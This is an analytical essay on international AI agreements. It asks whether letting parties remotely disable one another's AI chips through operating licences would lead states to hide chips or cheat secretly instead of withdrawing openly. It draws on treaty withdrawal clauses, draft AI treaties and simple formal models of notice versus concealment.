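# Whether remote shutdown of AI chips would turn open treaty withdrawal into covert cheating

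## Exit clauses, remote chip shutdown and the argument that links them

Some proposals for an international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) would let the parties shut down one another's AI chips remotely. One objection is that a state that expects to lose its chips once it announces its withdrawal has a reason to keep quiet and use the time before leaving to put its computing out of reach. Remote shutdown might therefore lead states to violate the treaty secretly instead of withdrawing openly. Whether this would happen depends partly on chip engineering and partly on how governments behave when a rival controls something they need.

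### Leaving a treaty

A withdrawal clause sets out how a state may leave a treaty. The state must normally notify the other parties, often giving its reasons, and then wait through a notice period before its withdrawal takes effect. The treaty still binds the state during that period. Leaving this way is called open withdrawal. North Korea followed this procedure, at least in form, when it announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) notes that other states have never universally recognised that withdrawal.

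A notice period warns the remaining parties that a state which has kept the rules so far may soon stop. It also gives them time to negotiate, since the state has not yet left and might stay in return for a concession, and time to prepare for the day the rules no longer bind it. In an AI agreement, preparation could include lifting the restrictions on their own chips, so that they are not the only side still restricted.

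The value of a few months of preparation depends on what the departing state holds when they end. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft treaty meant to halt work on AI far more capable than humans. The draft would allow a cap on annual chip production, partly to stop a party from stockpiling chips that would speed its work after withdrawal.

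A party that cheats covertly, instead of withdrawing openly, breaks the treaty or secretly prepares to break it while still claiming to comply. The other parties get no warning and no time to prepare. The violator's head start is the lead it gains between its first breach and their response, and the hope of a long head start is a large part of what makes cheating tempting.

### Why chips, and how to switch them off

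Proposals of this kind concentrate on chips because data and algorithms are easy to copy, while hardware is the input to advanced AI that one party can most easily deny another. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, attribute much of the field's recent progress to growth in computation. The computation used in the largest training runs grew more than fourfold a year over a decade, and GPT-4 took roughly a million times as much as the first GPT model of 2018. Developers get that computation from chips specialised for the arithmetic of neural networks, sometimes wiring together more than 100,000 for one system. High-end data-centre AI chips were less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, so rules can target them without affecting nearly all other computing.

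Few firms can make these chips. According to Scher and colleagues, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips for AI. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a type of machine that the process requires. Scher and colleagues add that China has an emerging supply chain. Domestic production matters a great deal to a state considering withdrawal, because a country with its own factories may be able to replace the chips it loses quickly, while one that buys all its AI chips abroad cannot.

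Remote shutdown means disabling chips from a distance, either by sending a command that stops them or by declining to renew a permission they need to run. Chips that another party can stop in either way are controlled chips, and all others are uncontrolled.

A shutdown command is easy to block because the owner of a chip also owns the cables that lead to it. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that supervises it. They conclude that an owner could block any stop signal, and that letting a permission lapse is the only reliable off-switch. This narrows the objection, because if a treaty relied on commands alone, a government could cut the cables and then give notice of withdrawal on the same day, with no need for years of secret preparation.

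An operating licence is a cryptographically signed file that permits a chip to run. When the licence expires, the chip stops or runs only restricted work. O'Gara and colleagues describe how such a licence would function.

- The licensing authority signs each licence with a secret key. The chip holds the matching public key in memory that nobody can rewrite, and uses it to reject forgeries.
- The licence names the one chip it is for and carries a number higher than that of the licence before it, which stops the owner from copying it to other chips or using it twice.
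- A meter counts some measure of use, such as clock cycles or energy. When the licensed amount runs out, a throttle slows the chip or halts it until a new licence arrives.

Petrie and colleagues suggest that several governments could share the authority to license chips, with each licence requiring the signatures of all, or a majority, of some group of states. They also describe a baseline ruleset, a set of small or known-safe computations that a chip could always run, even without a licence. With a generous baseline, a departing state would lose its ability to develop new AI systems but might keep the services it already depends on, so it would have less to fear from leaving.

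A refusal to renew a licence takes effect only when the current licence runs out, so the chips will shut down during the notice period only if the licence has less time left than the notice period. Petrie and colleagues give three months as an example of how often their chips might need a firmware update to keep working. If licences ran on the same schedule, a state that announced its withdrawal the day after a renewal could keep using its chips for almost three more months.

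In bargaining theory, a hostage is an asset that one party places within another's reach to guarantee a promise. Chips that run under another party's licence fit this definition, and each side can hold the other's chips hostage in this way. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the third part of the study that Petrie and colleagues open, considers a scheme in which each bloc of states could disable much of the others' AI computing. It expects that blocs would rarely use this power, and that the power would give states that are behind in AI some leverage over those ahead. But the chips guarantee a state's promise only while that state cannot secretly remove them from the other party's control.

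### What today's chips can and cannot do

No AI treaty that provides for remote shutdown appears to exist, and neither do chips that could be shut down remotely against a government's will. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) grades the readiness of each technique that a halt to AI development might need. Monitoring or restricting chips through mechanisms built into the hardware gets the lowest grade, which is reserved for techniques without working prototypes. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still describes enforcement embedded in hardware as "largely theoretical".

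Some of the technology needed for remote shutdown exists. Petrie and colleagues point to confidential computing, which encrypts data while a chip is processing it, and to attestation, which lets one device prove its security properties to another. O'Gara and colleagues note that modern AI chips already track many of the quantities that a licence would meter, and that Intel sells licences that unlock extra functions on some of its processors. But the technology still lacks resistance to tampering by the chip's owner. Chip designers have mostly worked to protect users from outsiders, whereas here the likely attacker is the user, who has the chip and may have a state laboratory in which to open it. Scher and colleagues accept that current technology probably has flaws that would let owners get round remote monitoring, so they would begin with inspectors on site or with the chips turned off.

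Anyone with physical access to AI chips can easily turn them off. Barnett and colleagues give data-centre-level controls, including chip kill-switches, their highest grade for readiness. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists the simplest method, which is to unplug the building or particular servers and confirm the shutdown by camera or power draw. Operating licences, by contrast, would probably require chips hardened during manufacture, according to the same paper. Unplugging is a weak sanction against a state that is leaving a treaty because the chips are on that state's territory, where the government can send the inspectors home.

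Manufacturers are making growing numbers of chips that can't be shut down remotely, and O'Gara and colleagues warn that every year of delay adds to the total. Any treaty with remote shutdown would start with many such chips already in existence.

### From shutdown to secrecy in five steps

The argument that remote shutdown would drive departing states into secrecy has several steps, set out below. Each step depends on different assumptions and has to be assessed with different evidence.

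1. Notice reveals intent. A state that announces its withdrawal tells the others that it wants to be free of the treaty's limits. The texts of withdrawal clauses show how much it has to disclose, and past withdrawals show what other governments made of the disclosure. An announcement can also be a bluff, meant to extract better terms.

2. The other parties can then disable the state's controlled chips while the treaty still binds it. For this the licences must expire in time and the hardware must hold. The others also need a legal ground for acting against a state that has not yet broken a rule. The verification article in the draft by Scher and colleagues, for instance, provides for disabling chips where compliance cannot be verified, and a departing state might avoid that condition for a while by letting the inspectors stay. Draft agreements are the evidence on the legal power, technical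 assessments on the hardware.

3. The state foresees the shutdown. This asks little of a government that reads the treaties it signs, but foresight matters only if the fear is strong enough to change what it does. The best available test is how governments and buyers have reacted to chips that they suspected of containing a remote off-switch.

4. It acts first, by purge or by bypass. A purge replaces controlled chips with uncontrolled ones before the other parties can react. A bypass keeps the controlled chips and defeats the mechanism that could disable them. Technical assessments can say whether either is possible unseen. Past arms programmes, and comparative studies of whether the threat of attack or sanctions pushes such programmes into hiding, can say whether governments choose that course when they have it.

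5. Notice comes late or never. Once the state has secured enough computing it may announce its withdrawal as a formality, or it may carry on as a nominal member and enjoy the others' restraint. Historical cases show the order in which states prepared and announced. Formal models can show when silence pays better than notice.

The purge need not be complete, because a state only has to find enough uncontrolled chips for whatever the treaty forbids. It can leave the rest running under licence as cover. *International Security Applications* warns that, under agreements that only verify what chips are doing, a government could let some chips "go missing", divert them to a secret data centre and blame ordinary losses. One remedy it suggests is operating licences, since a missing chip would stop working wherever it was if its licence was not renewed. Licences would therefore prevent this kind of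 cheating, but they also give states a motive to cheat in other ways.

A state has the strongest motive to bypass the shutdown mechanism secretly when its chips would yield to years of quiet effort but hold out against a few months of open effort. O'Gara and colleagues borrow a distinction between covertly adversarial settings, in which attackers spend heavily but do not want to be caught, and openly adversarial ones, in which they no longer care. Giving notice of withdrawal moves a state from the first setting to the second, where it can cut chips open without hiding the work and assign every laboratory in the country to it. If that would free enough chips before the licences lapse, the state can be open about leaving. If no amount of work would free them, starting early in secret gains it nothing either, and its only remaining option is a purge.

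### Where the argument comes from

No author appears to have set out all five steps in one place, though a search can easily miss a report or blog post. Most parts of the argument are in *International Security Applications*, which compares two types of agreement, one that only verifies compliance and one in which the chips themselves enforce the rules. Enforcement by the chips stops a state from withdrawing overnight. A state able to make its own chips could still leave gradually by producing uncontrolled ones, and the other states would have a chance to react.

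Secret circumvention is the worse case, because a state that had already bypassed the restrictions on its chips could use them freely at once, while its rivals would need time to unlock theirs. Its head start would therefore be longer than under an agreement based on verification alone. It might even shut down its rivals' chips by refusing to sign the renewals they needed. For these reasons, the study concludes that a verification-based agreement would probably be more stable than one that relies on remote shutdown.

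This comparison between kinds of agreement is close to the claim that remote shutdown favours cheats over honest leavers, but that claim concerns ways of leaving an agreement. Scher and colleagues supply part of the link to withdrawal. Their draft restricts chip-making equipment more tightly than chips because they fear a country that joins, builds up a supply chain while in good standing and then withdraws. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* discusses North Korea's exit alongside the revocation of computing licences, which it proposes as a penalty for violators. These works do not contain the further inference that a government would foresee such a penalty and prepare for it in secret before giving notice.

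A division of labour may explain why the parts have stayed separate. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) splits an AI agreement into its rules, its institutions and its technical means of enforcement, and covers only the last, leaving legal and sovereignty frictions aside. That is sensible for an engineering paper, but the objection is about how enforcement technology affects a state's use of its legal right to leave.

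### Stay, leave or cheat

A state that no longer wants to be in a treaty can stay and comply, leave openly by giving notice and complying until the notice period ends, or cheat. A state that secretly begins a purge or bypass is cheating, even if it later gives proper notice. Building up a domestic chip industry openly and within the rules does not fit neatly into any of these categories. A member that does this can shorten its eventual exit without deceiving anyone.

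Remote shutdown makes open withdrawal less attractive, since a state that announces its departure may lose its chips. A state that would otherwise have left may then cheat, but it may instead stay and comply, as the designers of such a mechanism would hope. Remote shutdown also gives states a reason not to cheat, because a state caught before it completes its purge or bypass loses its controlled chips too. This reason is stronger when detection is more likely. The objection succeeds only if a good share of the states deterred from leaving cheat secretly rather than comply, and if the harm they do outweighs the benefit of the others' compliance.

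A departing state has more to fear than chip shutdown. Under *Article XV*, the withdrawal clause in an earlier version of the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues, a state that has left remains open to "Protective Actions" if credible evidence points to work on superintelligence. In the later draft, these range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on AI hardware. Such threats give a government reason to hide its plans even if nobody can shut down its chips, so evidence that states become secretive under threat would not by itself show that remote shutdown makes them more so.

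## Treaty texts and draft AI agreements: what notice provides

Scher and colleagues cite the five treaties below as precedents for parts of their draft AI agreement. Each allows a party to withdraw without the others' consent after a wait of three to six months.

| Treaty | Notice | Reasons required | Who is told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT, 1968), on the spread of nuclear weapons, Article X | 3 months | Statement of the "extraordinary events" | All other parties and the UN Security Council |
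| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993), Article XVI | 90 days | The same | All other parties, the convention's Executive Council, the depositary and the UN Security Council |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty (1972), on missile defences, Article XV | 6 months | The same | The other party |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty (1987), Article XV | 6 months | The same | The other party |
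| New START (2010), on long-range nuclear weapons, Article XIV | 3 months | The same | The other party |

These notice periods come from the treaty texts. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), in its survey of comparable agreements, gives six months for the NPT, but Article X sets three. The three treaties between Washington and Moscow have since ended.

Each clause lets a state leave if it decides that extraordinary events related to the subject of the treaty have jeopardised its supreme interests, and requires its notice to state what those events were. The departing state alone judges whether events meet this standard, but the duty to explain is still unusual. Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, reviewed official collections of model clauses and found that the great majority require no justification. A typical notice is a letter of two or three paragraphs that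 names the treaty and a date.

An arms control notice is therefore more informative than most, but a state can satisfy the formula by describing what other countries have done, without saying what it will do after it withdraws. None of the five treaties requires it to give up what it built or kept as a member. Helfer cites the common complaint that the NPT lets a country build nuclear facilities for peaceful purposes, give 90 days' notice and then use them for weapons work.

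### How long a notice period should be

Exit terms vary much more outside arms control. A member of the International Monetary Fund can leave at any time, as Huikuri (2023) notes, while a party to the Paris Agreement on climate change had to wait three years before it could give a year's notice. The Energy Charter Treaty, which protects investors, continues to cover existing investments for 20 years after a state withdraws. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets out the general rules for treaties, provides a default of twelve months' notice where a treaty has no exit clause but its parties meant to allow withdrawal. Huysmans and Crombez (2016) report in *Exit Clauses* that more than half the treaties in a sample studied by the political scientist Barbara Koremenos depart from that default.

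Koremenos and Nau (2010), in *Exit, No Exit*, analysed the exit clauses of 86 agreements and linked their design to the problem each agreement had to solve. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) draws on their work for the idea that relatively long notice periods discourage free-riding. If a state has to wait a year, it cannot benefit from the others' restraint and then leave suddenly when that suits it. The others can also join more confidently, because they know that no member can leave without warning.

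This reasoning depends on the departing state obeying the rules while it waits. A long notice period does not stop a state that has already started to cheat, and it makes leaving properly more burdensome.

Remote shutdown would further increase the disadvantage of giving notice. Suppose again that operating licences ran for three months, and that the other parties stopped renewing them on the day they received notice. Under a twelve-month clause, the departing state would still be bound by the treaty for between nine and twelve months after its controlled chips stopped. Under the NPT's three-month clause, this period would last at most three months. A longer notice period would therefore give the other parties more warning, but it would also increase the penalty for giving notice.

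### Leaving openly as an alternative to breach

Helfer asks why any government would leave a treaty publicly if it could cheat privately and probably escape detection. Part of his answer is that a state following the exit procedure breaks no rule, so the other parties cannot take it before the treaty's tribunal, impose the treaty's sanctions or stop performing their own obligations in response. Its reputation also suffers less, at least if it doesn't leave treaties often, because it has shown that it will follow procedures even when it dislikes the result.

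Helfer also discusses notice as a bargaining move, which he thinks works best for treaties that set a common standard, such as the language of air traffic control. No state gains by secretly using a different language from everyone else, so a dissatisfied state has good reason to complain in public.

A treaty limiting AI would resemble the ozone and climate agreements, which Helfer places in a separate group because each member can profit by breaking the rules while the others keep them. Members of such a treaty can cheat secretly instead of giving notice, and the main advantages of withdrawing openly are protection from sanctions and a better reputation. A power to shut down a departing state's chips would remove much of that protection, so the objection that remote shutdown would encourage covert cheating is a serious concern for treaty design, regardless of what is technically possible.

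Helfer warns that overly strict exit rules may stop states from joining, or lead to widespread violations if compliance becomes unexpectedly burdensome. A permissive clause gives members that would otherwise become habitual violators a way to leave, but he does not measure this effect. His count of 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties registered with the United Nations between 1945 and 2004 shows that governments do use exit clauses, but a register of formal notices does not record secret breaches.

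He does recount one relevant experiment, in which John Orbell and colleagues altered the prisoner's dilemma, a game where each player does better by cheating whatever the others do. They offered a fixed payment to anyone who left. They expected the cooperative players to leave, since these earned the least by staying, but more cheats than cooperators left. That fits the idea of a safety valve, because the exit removed the players who were doing the damage. But the experiment made leaving deliberately attractive, and people playing for money are very different from governments deciding about their data centres.

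### A draft that takes the chips away

The November 2025 draft agreement is by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit. Its Article XV keeps the "extraordinary events" formula but changes almost all the terms attached to it. A departing state must give 12 months' notice to the Coalition Technical Body, the agency that would run the agreement's inspections. Unlike the five treaties in the table, the draft does not require the state to say what the events were.

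During those 12 months the state must help the agency and the members of the Executive Council, the agreement's governing body, certify that it will be unable to develop or run dangerous AI after it leaves. It must send all its covered chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment abroad, into custody that the Council approves, or make them permanently inoperable. A cluster is covered if it has more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, so a departing state would lose practically every serious AI facility on its territory. It could also still face protective actions, including military strikes.

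Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these duties go further than the earlier withdrawal clauses they could readily find. They want barriers to withdrawal because a state that left to race for superintelligence might lead others to follow, and they note that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme. They also say that surrendering its chips would benefit the departing state, because other countries have less reason to attack a state that has verifiably given up its AI hardware.

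A government could easily see it differently. The Executive Council would begin with two members, the United States and China, so if either left, the other would be a principal supervisor of the dismantling. A state that wants to leave to build more powerful AI would lose the chips it needs by announcing its departure. It therefore has a strong motive to hide some of them first, even though the draft contains no remote shutdown.

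This complicates the objection, because some of the secrecy that critics might blame on remote shutdown would come from the terms of exit. Remote shutdown would make the loss of computing certain. Under Article XV as drafted, the chips stay on the departing state's soil until that state hands them over, so it could give notice, refuse to cooperate and dare the others to use force. A nuclear power might think that risk worth taking. If the others could stop the chips from a distance, open defiance would no longer work, and a government that wanted to keep its computing would have to comply or prepare in secret. A weaker state would have less to gain from defiance with or without remote shutdown, since it would have more reason to fear strikes.

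The notes to Article XV mention shutdown as a measure that worried parties could add. American and Chinese officials could install kill switches in each other's covered clusters, so that either side could permanently turn off the other's chips. Or several parties could jointly license all new chips and stop approving the licences of a state that withdrew. Parties could also place key AI infrastructure in third countries, where others could confiscate or destroy it. Scher and colleagues adopt none of these options and say their draft sticks to "minimal deterrence methods". That description fits the draft's enforcement mechanisms but understates what a withdrawing state stands to lose. The notes do not discuss whether kill switches or licences would make a state less willing to give notice.

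### Finke's four months

Finke assumes, more pessimistically, that the parties (the NATO countries and China, in this scenario) cannot halt one another's AI development, and that a state complies mainly because a violation would damage its reputation.

Finke then imagines a party wanting to leave because a country outside the agreement, previously far behind, has acquired enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and is starting to build a data centre for them. The parties need to be free of the limit in time to stay ahead. The fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale data centre is 12 months, but the fastest build so far took around four, so Finke recommends four months' notice. That is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of the agreements that Koremenos and Nau analysed. Finke adds that the figure should change if construction gets faster, or if large-scale monitoring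 gives the parties early warning of a rival's build-up.

The two proposals differ by eight months largely because the notice period serves a different purpose in each. Scher and colleagues want enough time to dismantle a country's AI industry under supervision. Finke wants the period to be short enough that a member with a good reason to leave isn't overtaken while it waits. If no outsider could catch up, Finke would prefer no withdrawal clause.

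Finke's arrangement gives a dissatisfied state fewer reasons to cheat because the state keeps its chips when it leaves. It can also wait for the agreement to end, which would happen after five years unless the parties agreed on conditions for relaxing the limits or extended it by two years. But Finke notes a drawback of fixed end dates. Developers who expect the agreement to lapse can spend the final period preparing to expand. That would be large-scale preparation for exit, and the agreement might allow much of it.

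Finke also argues that states are more likely to violate an agreement that leaves them too little sovereignty, and expects them to reach that point sooner when nobody can halt their chips. This counts against the objection to remote shutdown, because it suggests that an agreement with a shutdown power could restrict states more before they cheat. But Finke doesn't distinguish open withdrawal from secret violation in this passage, or consider a state that gets round the shutdown mechanism, so the point is a plausible claim about deterrence more than an answer to the objection. The four-month figure also doesn't transfer directly to an agreement with operating licences, because with three-month licences every controlled chip could stop before the notice ran out.

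### When secret preparation is already a breach

A government can plan to leave a treaty without violating it. It can commission legal advice, draw up budgets and decide on a date without telling anyone. It can also do anything the treaty permits, such as building up a civilian nuclear industry under the NPT. The general duty to perform treaties in good faith continues until withdrawal takes effect, but it would be hard to argue that this duty requires a government to disclose its plans.

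A purge or bypass, by contrast, would probably violate at least the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. The draft prohibits concentrations of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities, so a secret reserve of chips would become a violation while it was still tiny by the standards of AI development. The draft also forbids research that endangers the agreement's verification methods. A laboratory trying to defeat the monitoring hardware would probably break that rule as soon as it started work. Finally, the draft adopts the ABM Treaty's ban on deliberate concealment that impedes verification by satellites and other national means of surveillance.

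Under a looser treaty that limited the size of training runs but did not track chips, a state could buy or build uncontrolled chips for years without disclosing them and remain fully compliant until it used them. Whether this preparation legally counts as covert cheating therefore depends on the treaty's wording, even if the effect on the other parties is the same either way.

Proving a breach would be harder than defining one. Under the draft, a government accused of violating the agreement has 36 hours to acknowledge the concern and five days to clarify. The Executive Council can then order it to relinquish AI hardware. But the Council must agree by consensus to inspect a suspected site, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. The draft relies on national intelligence services and whistleblowers for evidence that inspections don't provide. It promises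 asylum to people who report violations, including planned ones, so an engineer could report a purge before it began.

Giving notice later would not erase the offence. According to *Exiting Custom* (Helfer, 2010), a state that exits remains responsible for violations committed before its withdrawal took effect. This may not worry a government that expects its head start to be decisive.

### Shutting chips down during the notice period

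A state that withdraws openly is in a much stronger legal position than one that cheats covertly. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, the parties to a treaty may suspend it in response to a material breach, meaning a repudiation of the treaty or a violation of one of its essential provisions. A state that gives notice under the treaty's exit clause and follows the rules until its withdrawal takes effect has not committed a material breach.

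The other possible ground is the law of countermeasures, which lets a state respond to another state's earlier wrong with an act that would normally be unlawful. Helfer finds that neither the Vienna Convention nor the rules of state responsibility authorise such action against a state that withdraws from a treaty according to its terms. A government that tried it might itself be in breach, and the departing state could then retaliate. The UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility also require countermeasures to be reversible as far as possible. If a state had committed a real violation, withholding its licences would meet that condition, since the others could sign new ones, but using a permanent kill switch would not.

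The parties need to justify a shutdown as a countermeasure only if it would otherwise be unlawful, and a treaty could be drafted to make it lawful. If members had promised to renew the licences of every compliant state, refusing to renew during the notice period would break that promise. Refusing would be unfriendly but legal if renewal were discretionary or if the treaty ended it when a state gave notice. A shutdown command is more intrusive because it acts directly on equipment in another country, and states would presumably want to accept or reject it explicitly when they joined.

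Article XV would leave a departing state vulnerable even without such a clause. A state that gave notice and then delayed removing its chips would violate the agreement during the notice period, giving the others grounds to act. The draft also permits protective actions against a state that "imminently intends" to develop superintelligence. A rival could treat the notice as part of the evidence of that intent, although the draft makes such actions a last resort and has the Council review them.

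Once withdrawal takes effect, the remaining parties have the better legal case for withholding licences, because nobody normally owes a licence to a non-member. Their right to use force is more doubtful. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but lawyers dispute how far that right covers pre-emptive attacks, and a state that has left may argue that its consent to protective actions ended with its membership. Article XV is meant to prevent that argument by keeping former members subject to those actions. The Energy Charter Treaty shows that some obligations can outlast membership, but its requirement to protect investors for 20 years is much easier for a state to accept than the bombing of a data centre.

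Notifying the UN Security Council also gives it a chance to act. Helfer quotes Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, who argued that the Council could intervene early if it found that a withdrawal from the NPT threatened peace. The United States and China can veto the Council's resolutions, so the threat of intervention would apply mainly to other countries.

A government considering withdrawal would still have to ask whether its rivals would obey the law. Helfer gives two reasons to expect restraint. First, states that may want to leave a treaty themselves have an interest in keeping exit safe. Second, sanctions are costly and hard to coordinate, so each country prefers to let another impose them. The United States, for example, passed laws allowing trade sanctions over whaling, but studies Helfer cites found it had never imposed them on a whaling state.

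That second reason is weak when the sanction is refusing to sign a licence. Refusing places almost no burden on a member. If every member has to sign, it also needs no coordination, because a single rival could stop the departing state's chips by withholding its signature.

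## Formal models: when a state prefers concealment to notice

A government that expects its rivals to withhold their signatures must weigh what it would lose by announcing its withdrawal against what it would risk by hiding its plans. Economists have studied much the same choice among people who have broken a rule and must decide whether to report it. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, ask when firms and individuals will report their own violations, such as a leak of toxic waste.

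In their model, someone who reports a violation pays a fixed penalty. Someone who keeps quiet pays a larger one, but only if an inspection uncovers the violation. People who care only about the average result will report if the fixed penalty is no more than the larger penalty multiplied by the chance of detection. Suppose the fine for hiding a leak is $1,000 and inspectors find one hidden leak in four. Firms will then report their leaks if the fine for reporting is no more than $250.

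An authority that charges exactly $250 for a reported leak deters as many leaks as before. It also saves money by not having to inspect the firms that report, and it may learn of a leak early enough to limit the damage. Notice of withdrawal gives the remaining parties to a treaty a similar chance to prepare.

Kaplow and Shavell suspect that real authorities often reduce penalties too little for people who report themselves. They add that some people keep quiet because they underestimate the risk of being caught, and others because they know their own risk is low. A government that can choose where to hide its chips and whom to tell may well know that its own risk is low.

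Unlike someone who confesses, a state that gives notice of withdrawal has committed no offence and is announcing something it plans to do. The penalties would also come from rivals who may gain from the state's weakness, not from a single authority concerned with everyone's welfare. But the state still weighs the penalty it expects for giving notice against a larger one it may escape by staying silent, and remote shutdown increases the penalty for giving notice.

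### The cost of notice and the cost of cheating

A worked example shows how this comparison might come out. The numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured these quantities for a real state.

- L is the value of the controlled chips to the state: 100.
- s is the chance that the others shut the chips down after notice: 0.8.
- R is the other cost of leaving openly, such as lost trade and goodwill: 10.
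- c is the cost of a purge: 20.
- p is the chance that the others detect the purge before it is complete: 0.4.
- F is the extra penalty if they do: 50.

A state that withdraws openly loses sL + R, which is 80 + 10 = 90. A state that cheats loses c + p(L + F) on average, which is 20 + 0.4 × 150 = 80. If it is caught in the middle of a purge, it loses its chips (L) and incurs the extra penalty (F). The state therefore loses less by cheating as long as the chance of detection (p) is below about 0.47.

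If nobody could shut the chips down, the state could cheat without a purge. Breaking the rules in secret would risk the extra penalty, for an average loss of pF = 20. Open withdrawal would mean a loss of only 10, so a state that wanted to leave would give notice.

Whether the state wants to leave at all depends on how much it values freedom from the treaty's limits. The table shows what three states would do.

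| Value of freedom | No shutdown power | Shutdown power, p = 0.4 | Shutdown power, p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | Leaves openly | Stays | Stays |
| 85 | Leaves openly | Cheats | Stays |
| 95 | Leaves openly | Cheats | Leaves openly |

With a detection chance of 0.4, the shutdown power deters the state that values freedom at 70, because it would lose more than that by either cheating or giving notice. The state that values freedom at 85 gains 5 by cheating. If the detection chance rises to 0.6, the loss from cheating rises to 110, and this state stays in the treaty too. A state that values freedom at 95 would then go back to leaving openly, because it would still lose only 90 by giving notice.

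At the lower detection rate, the shutdown power keeps every state that values freedom at between 10 and 80 in the treaty, but leads every state that values it above 80 to cheat secretly instead of leaving openly. The states that cheat are those that most want to build what the treaty forbids, and the harm from one of them might outweigh the benefit of keeping several less motivated states in compliance.

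A state's choice depends on the chance of shutdown as well as the chance of detection. With p at 0.4, a state becomes indifferent between notice and cheating if the chance of shutdown after notice falls from 0.8 to 0.7, so a treaty that gave departing states some protection could lead them to give notice.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that a rational violator will choose the route on which it is least likely to be caught, so the probability of detection, p, is roughly the detection rate on that route. *How to Catch a GPU* acknowledges that its threshold for a detectable facility, the equivalent of 10,000 H100 chips, comes from a single analysis, and that researchers have not studied active concealment enough.

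### What changes the result

The calculation assumes that governments care only about average losses. A state that cheats loses 20 if it succeeds and 170 if it fails, while a state that gives notice loses either 10 or 110. A cautious government might prefer notice even though its average loss is higher. The calculation also treats a purge as all or nothing, but a real state could stop halfway with part of its computing secured.

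A more important assumption is that a state gets the full value of its freedom even if it loses its chips. The 100 is what the chips are worth in uses the treaty allows, and the value of freedom is what the state could gain by going beyond those uses. But a state with no chips cannot do much with its freedom.

Suppose, at the other extreme, that freedom is worthless to a state that has lost its chips. A state that gives notice then has only a 20 percent chance of benefiting from its freedom, while one that cheats has a 60 percent chance. Cheating is worthwhile only for a state that values freedom above about 133, so the shutdown power deters many more states than before. But any state that still wants to leave does better by cheating than by giving notice. Increasing the chance of detection to 0.6 raises the threshold for cheating to 275 but doesn't make notice attractive, since giving notice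 is worthwhile only above 450. Real states would fall somewhere in between. A country with its own chip factories would be closer to the original example, because it could rebuild after a shutdown.

A state that cheats successfully also gains a head start, because the others still observe the limits. If the head start is worth 20, a 60 percent chance of getting it is worth 12, which reduces the expected loss from cheating from 80 to 68. The state that values freedom at 70 now cheats as well, and the detection rate at which notice becomes the option with the smaller expected loss rises from 0.47 to 0.53.

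However, the head start also weakens the case against remote shutdown. Without any shutdown power, the same 12 reduces the cost of cheating from 20 to 8, which is less than the 10 that notice costs, so the state would cheat even if nobody could shut down its chips. In this example, any head start worth more than about 17 has that effect. If governments believe that a few months' lead in AI could be decisive, many of them might choose secrecy under any treaty, with or without remote shutdown.

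The incentive to cheat may also grow over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development agreed between a leading country and a follower six months behind it. In the model, computing capacity doubles every six months even while both countries comply, so a country that starts cheating later has more chips and reaches the frozen frontier sooner. The follower would need 12 months to catch up if it started cheating at the beginning of the pause, but only 5.74 months if it started two years in.

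As the time for a response shrinks, deterring a secret advance takes more monitoring. In the main example, monitoring starts to cost more than the agreement is worth to one of the countries 18.9 months into the pause, when the follower could catch up in 6.89 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last 31.8 months. More evenly matched rivals have less time to respond from the outset. A follower six months behind but with as much computing as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

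Gan takes these inputs from a scenario, so the dates are not forecasts. The model includes neither remote shutdown nor withdrawal by notice. It suggests that a detection rate high enough to deter cheating in a treaty's first year may be too low in its third. A cap on chip production, which the draft by Scher and colleagues would allow, should slow the rise in the detection rate needed by limiting how much computing a late cheat could use.

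### When neither side gains by cheating

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, by Onni Aarne and James Petrie, models two rival blocs that have agreed to limit AI. Each can comply or secretly break the rules. Once one side detects cheating, it abandons the limits too, and the two race.

The value of continued cooperation is 1, and the value of losing the race is 0. U(W) is the value of winning. P(doom) is the chance that the race ends in a catastrophe that leaves both sides with nothing, such as a great-power war or a loss of control over AI. P(W|D) is the chance that the side that cheated first goes on to win. Cooperation is stable if

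U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1.

The left side is what a bloc can expect if it cheats first, and the right side is what it already has. If winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent, cooperation holds as long as the first cheater's chance of winning is below 0.74, so a government would need odds of about three to one in its favour before cheating made sense.

Aarne and Petrie base the 10 percent on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, in which the median respondent put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5 percent or more. Aarne and Petrie assume that an uncoordinated race would be more dangerous than the future those researchers had in mind.

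The threshold is sensitive to how much a government values winning. If winning is worth 2 instead of 1.5, the threshold falls to 0.56, and the chance of catastrophe would have to be about a third to restore it. Aarne and Petrie also admit that treating defeat as no better than catastrophe is unrealistic, since most states would rather be conquered by people than destroyed by machines. If defeat were worth 0.3, the threshold would drop from 0.74 to 0.68.

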